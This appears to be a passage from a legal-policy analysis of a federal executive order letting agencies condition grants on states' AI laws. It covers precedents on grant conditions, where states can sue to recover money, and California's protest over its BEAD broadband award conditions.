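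Section 5(a), on broadband, depends on the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws, but an agency applying section 5(b) need not wait for that list. Section 5(b) covers any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, "including" laws on the list and laws the Justice Department has challenged. An agency could therefore decide that SB 53 is inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It could also penalise a state whose law the Justice Department had challenged before any judge had ruled on the challenge.

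Section 5(b) has no deadline and doesn't require agencies to publish their conclusions, so a state might learn of a condition only when it reads the invitation to apply for a grant.

### Which money is most exposed

The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year in grants, and Bullock estimates that more than a quarter of this is discretionary. The difference between formula and discretionary grants affects how much freedom an agency has:

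- **Formula grants** go to every state that qualifies, in amounts Congress has fixed by a rule. BEAD is one of these, as a legal opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2025) notes. The agency checks that a state meets the requirements in the statute, and has little room to add its own.
- **Discretionary grants** usually go to the winners of a competition. Congress sets the purpose and some criteria, and the agency picks among the applicants. It can turn down a good proposal because it prefers another.

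Even a discretionary grant has to serve the purpose Congress gave it. Suppose Illinois applies for one grant to repair bridges and another to help rural hospitals use AI. An agency could plausibly ask whether state rules would slow the hospital project, although SB 315 regulates frontier model developers, not hospitals. It would have no similar reason to consider SB 315 when choosing which bridges to repair. Bullock therefore expects most discretionary grants to be safe, but he thinks an agency may be able to withhold a few for almost any reason.

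An agency also has more freedom before it makes an award than after. Once a state has signed a grant agreement and hired staff, it can object under Pennhurst that the government is changing the terms. But many agreements let the agency end the grant early. The BEAD terms that NTIA (2025) issued in November 2025 allow termination if an award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". In August 2025 President Trump told agencies to make discretionary grants easier to cancel in this way.

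An agency could claim that discouraging state AI laws had become one of its priorities. The state's best answer is that the same clause of the BEAD terms permits termination on this ground only "to the extent authorized by law". If Congress never allowed the agency to consider AI laws, calling that goal a priority would not authorize the termination.

### Conditions that presidents added without Congress

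In January 2017 President Trump ordered his administration to deny federal grants to "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their help with immigration enforcement. San Francisco and Santa Clara County sued, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for them 2–1 in *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018). Chief Judge Sidney Thomas reasoned that only Congress has the power to put conditions on federal grants, so the executive branch could not withhold the money without Congress's authorisation. He also noted that Congress had considered similar measures and had not passed them. Congress later considered the AI moratorium and did not pass it either.

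Judge Ferdinand Fernandez dissented because the order told officials to act lawfully. He called the counties' fears an "imagined beast", according to the Associated Press' *Trump order to withhold funding from sanctuary cities is illegal court says*. The majority thought that instruction could not make the order lawful, because the order's plain purpose was to withhold the money.

The AI order has a similar clause. Section 5(b) is also more tentative than the 2017 order, because it asks agencies to determine whether they "may" add a condition. In Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees (2025), the Supreme Court let agencies continue planning mass layoffs under an order that required them to follow the law, without deciding whether any particular plan was lawful. A suit against section 5(b) itself would therefore probably come too early, and a state would have to wait until an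 agency imposed a condition.

The result would then depend heavily on the statute that authorizes the grant, as two groups of cases about police funding show.

The first group concerned immigration conditions that the Justice Department added to a formula grant in 2017. The First, Third, Seventh and Ninth Circuits rejected conditions of this kind. The Second Circuit upheld them in New York v. Department of Justice (2020), partly because the statute let the attorney general require applicants to comply with "all other applicable Federal laws". The government can still rely on that precedent in New York, but the decision would give little support to an AI condition, because no federal law forbids states to regulate frontier developers and the president cannot create one by executive order.

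The other case, City of Los Angeles v. Barr (2019), concerned competitive grants for hiring police officers. The Justice Department gave extra points to cities that focused on illegal immigration or agreed to cooperate with federal agents. Los Angeles did neither and got no grant. The Ninth Circuit upheld the scoring because a city could still win without those points and the department could reasonably connect immigration enforcement with public safety.

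Federal agencies could copy this approach by taking a few points off Illinois's application instead of excluding the state. This is probably the safest way to carry out section 5(b). Illinois would struggle to prove that it lost a particular grant because of SB 315, and a judge would be less likely to call a small disadvantage coercive. The agency would still need some link between AI laws and the grant's purpose.

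### The transport and emergency grants

In April 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced that recipients of his department's funding would have to cooperate with federal immigration enforcement. A group of states sued on May 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Transportation*. Some applicants had to accept the condition by June 20 or lose their chance at a grant, so the U.S. District Court for Rhode Island (2025) blocked it in a short order on June 19. The court found no "plausible connection" between immigration enforcement and the purposes Congress had given the department, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy.

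McConnell (2025), the court's chief judge, gave the 20 states a final victory on November 4. He found the condition unlawful for three separate reasons, which Bullock lists:

1. The statutes that created the grants did not give the department authority to impose it.
2. The department's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", which violates the APA.
3. The condition violated the constitutional limits on federal spending.

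McConnell wrote that Congress could have tried to make transport money depend on help with immigration enforcement. Without a clear sign that it had, he would not assume that the department could impose a condition "so obviously unrelated" to transport (quoted in FreightWaves' *Judge rejects DOT's immigration enforcement tie*). His reasoning applies just as strongly to a condition on AI regulation, and perhaps more so, since Congress has at least passed detailed laws on immigration.

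The Justice Department filed a notice of appeal on January 2, 2026, but no appeal reached the First Circuit's docket, according to *DOJ abandons appeal cementing ruling on DOT grant conditions* in the construction magazine ENR. The decision binds the Transportation Department in its dealings with the states that sued, but one trial judge's reasoning does not bind other judges, and the government avoided an appellate precedent by dropping the appeal. ENR therefore goes too far in concluding that the limits are now "settled law" for both formula and discretionary transport grants.

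Judge William Smith of the same Rhode Island court reached a similar result on emergency grants in Illinois v. Federal Emergency Management Agency (2025). He struck down immigration conditions on money that states use to prepare for disasters and terrorist attacks. The Department of Homeland Security then left the conditions in its grant agreements, with a note that they would apply if a higher court overturned or paused his ruling. Smith ordered the department to remove them.

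Vague conditions have also done poorly in court. In April 2026 a federal judge in California reinforced an injunction that protects cities and counties from "impermissibly vague" grant conditions about immigration and diversity policies (Chiem, 2026, *Judge Extends Ban On 'Vague' DOT, Other Grant Conditions*). An AI condition that simply repeated section 5(b) would also be vague, because a state could not know whether, for example, a law requiring companies to label AI-generated videos "conflicts with the policy" of a minimally burdensome framework. An agency could fix this by naming the laws it objected to.

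Agencies sometimes withdraw a policy after being sued over it, but this does not necessarily end the case. In March 2026 the First Circuit upheld an injunction against a government-wide spending freeze, although the administration had cancelled the memo announcing it. Chief Judge David Barron wrote that the states were challenging the directive, "not the piece of paper that contained it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Halt on White House Spending Freeze Upheld by First Circuit* (2026).

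### When a state has to sue for money

A state that has lost an existing grant may have to sue in a different court, which can order much less relief. This problem is unrelated to AI or to the Constitution's limits on grant conditions.

The federal government is immune from lawsuits unless Congress consents to them, which it has done in two relevant laws. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), federal district courts, the ordinary trial courts, can set aside unlawful agency decisions. Under the Tucker Act, the Court of Federal Claims can award money to someone whose contract the government broke. A cancelled grant somewhat resembles both kinds of case, so the state can describe it as an unlawful policy and the government can describe it as a contract dispute.

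In Department of Education v. California (2025), eight states challenged the cancellation of teacher-training grants. A district court temporarily ordered the department to keep paying. In April the Supreme Court paused that order by 5–4, reasoning that the APA probably does not let a district court enforce "a contractual obligation to pay money". The majority also noted that the states had enough money to keep the programs running meanwhile and could recover any unpaid funds later.

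Four months later, the Court treated the two kinds of claim separately in National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association (2025). The NIH had cancelled hundreds of millions of dollars in grants under new guidance that discouraged research on subjects such as diversity and gender identity. District Judge Young found both the guidance and the cancellations unlawful.

Four justices would have paused the district court's whole ruling, and four would have left all of it in force. As in Pork Producers, Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote. She thought the district court could probably review the guidance, because it was a policy, but that claims for the cancelled grants belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. The ruling against the guidance therefore stayed in force, but the states and researchers lost, for the time being, the order restoring the grant money.

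Both decisions were interim orders, made quickly and without full argument, but lower courts are still expected to follow them in similar cases. For a state with an AI law, the results would probably be as follows.

| What an agency does | Where the state would probably sue | What it could win |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an AI condition to next year's grant applications | District court | Removal of the condition, though the agency still chooses the winners |
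| Announces that it will cancel grants to states with AI laws | District court | An order setting the policy aside |
| Cancels a grant the state has already signed | Court of Federal Claims | Money, possibly years later |
| Refuses to release BEAD money because of an AI law | District court in Washington, D.C. | Uncertain, because of BEAD's own limits on review |

The Court of Federal Claims is a poor substitute. It generally cannot order an agency to restore a grant or stop using a condition. A state could not rely solely on a claim that the condition violates the constitutional limits on federal spending, because the court mostly hears claims for money and those limits do not entitle anyone to payment. The state would have to show that the agency broke the grant agreement, and in St. Bernard Parish v. United States (2017) one of the court's judges doubted whether a similar agreement was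 the kind of contract the court could enforce.

Congress has also barred the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case while another court is considering a claim based on the same facts. A state that wanted both to overturn the policy and to recover its money might have to finish one lawsuit before starting the other.

States can reply with Bowen v. Massachusetts (1988), in which the Supreme Court let a district court decide a dispute over Medicaid payments. Under Bowen, a suit to set aside an unlawful decision is not a claim for damages, even if the government ends up paying as a result. After the NIH case, this argument is strongest when a state challenges the rule and does not ask for payment. The transport ruling fits that pattern because McConnell removed a condition from the grant agreements and did not order the department to pay any particular bill.

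A state is better off suing as soon as an agency announces a condition. If Illinois waited until the agency cancelled a $10 million grant, it might have to lay off the people the grant paid and then spend years trying to recover the money.

Even a favorable ruling may not release grant money quickly. In May 2025 President Trump ended the $2.75 billion Digital Equity Act program, which taught people to use the internet, because he considered it racially discriminatory. In July 2026 Judge John Bates ruled that the president could not cancel a program Congress had created, but he agreed that the government could not use race as a basis for awarding the grants. *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars* (Tribble, 2026) found that programs were still stalled that September, and that a nonprofit that had expected almost $26 million was still waiting.

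### California takes the money under protest

A state can also accept a grant and say that it does not accept one of the conditions. California tried this with its broadband award in November 2026.

The award was for $1.42 billion, to connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. Under Condition 50, a term NTIA had added a year earlier, California had to promise not to enforce rules on prices or net neutrality against any internet provider that received BEAD money. Net neutrality is the principle that a provider may not block or slow down particular websites and apps. The promise applies to everything those providers do in the state, including in places BEAD does not fund.

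Van Schewick (2026), a Stanford law professor and prominent supporter of net neutrality, calculates in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* that the promise would last 14 years. About 69% of the money would go to five large companies, including Comcast and AT&T. The rules that California could no longer enforce include one requiring Verizon to offer a $20-a-month plan to people with low incomes. The advocacy group Public Knowledge estimates that the condition could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040, according to Johnson (2026), in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. Even a quarter of that amount would be more than the grant is worth.

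NTIA gives two main reasons for Condition 50. It says that state price and net neutrality rules raise providers' costs, making providers more likely to default on BEAD projects. It also argues that because Congress barred NTIA from regulating broadband prices, letting states do so would contradict what Congress wanted. The second argument is weak because a limit on a federal agency's power is not a limit on the states. The first at least concerns the companies building the networks. BEAD has no such link to an AI developer's safety framework, so a court could easily uphold Condition 50 and still reject an AI condition.

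Governor Newsom had until November 1 to decide whether to accept the award (Dayen, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, 2026). In a letter dated November 2, the California Public Utilities Commission accepted it and reserved the right to challenge its terms. The commission said it could not waive its duties under state law or make promises for other state officials. NTIA answered that the award's terms "constitute the entire agreement" (quoted in The Dispute Index, *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition*, 2026). *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration gave the letter little weight.

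Under ordinary contract law, NTIA probably has the better argument, because a party that accepts an offer cannot change its terms in a covering letter. Van Schewick also thinks the letter preserves California's legal arguments but does not change the terms. She had urged the state to sue before accepting.

An agency cannot use a contract to gain a power that Congress did not give it, so a recipient's signature does not make an unlawful condition lawful. In the transport case, McConnell's order removed the immigration condition from all of the U.S. Department of Transportation's grant agreements, and the department had to notify recipients. However, the states in that case sued within weeks of the policy, and the government would argue that California took the money knowing what it was agreeing to.

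The internet providers are a more urgent problem for California, which must copy the promise word for word into its contract with each one. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), a memo for those companies, says that the clause gives them an enforceable right and that they should report any state that changes it. Once California has signed, Comcast could rely on the clause in its own lawsuit, even if NTIA no longer pursued the matter.

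The most useful part of California's letter is therefore the commission's statement that it would sign these contracts only if the disagreements were resolved. Until then, no company gets the right, but nobody can start building with the money either. The state can keep objecting, but 270,000 homes and businesses have to wait while it does.

The dispute does not involve SB 53, but it suggests how an AI condition might work. A little under $500 million of California's BEAD allocation is left after the construction award, and NTIA could put an AI clause in the terms for that money. The state might send another letter, and it would be in a somewhat better position than with Condition 50 unless NTIA also made it write the promise into contracts with private companies.

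Section 5(b) would raise the question of who can commit a state to an agreement. If a public university in California won a federal research grant, its lawyers could not promise that the attorney general would stop enforcing SB 53. An agency that insisted on a binding agreement would need one from someone with power over enforcement, and perhaps from the legislature. That would make it harder for an agency to get such a promise quietly in the paperwork for a small grant.

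### Have the threats changed state AI bills?

There is good evidence that even legally doubtful threats to federal money can change what governments do. The day after the 2017 sanctuary order, the mayor of Miami-Dade County told its jails to resume holding people at the request of immigration officials, citing the risk to the county's federal funding. No court had yet ruled, and the county had not lost any money. Johnson reports that every other state had accepted its BEAD award before California did, but this is weaker evidence because many of those states had no net neutrality law to give up.

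For AI bills, the case rests more on inference. Bullock's prediction that section 5 would influence state legislators is plausible, but he made it in December 2025, before they had time to react. He expects politicians in Republican states to avoid conflict with the administration anyway. If a Republican legislature abandons a bill, the reason could be the money, loyalty to the president or a dislike of regulation.

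Colorado shows how hard it is to separate these causes. The December order criticised the state's law on algorithmic discrimination by name, and five months later the state replaced it with a much narrower one. The funding threat may have contributed, but the governor's long-standing doubts or the lawsuit by xAI and the Justice Department could be enough to explain the change.

Better evidence would be a sponsor's statement that she withdrew a bill because of a particular grant, or a letter to a state in which a federal agency named both the bill and the funding. Researchers could also compare states that depend heavily on discretionary grants with similar states that don't, to see whether AI bills fail more often in the first group. That comparison would still miss bills that legislators decided not to introduce.
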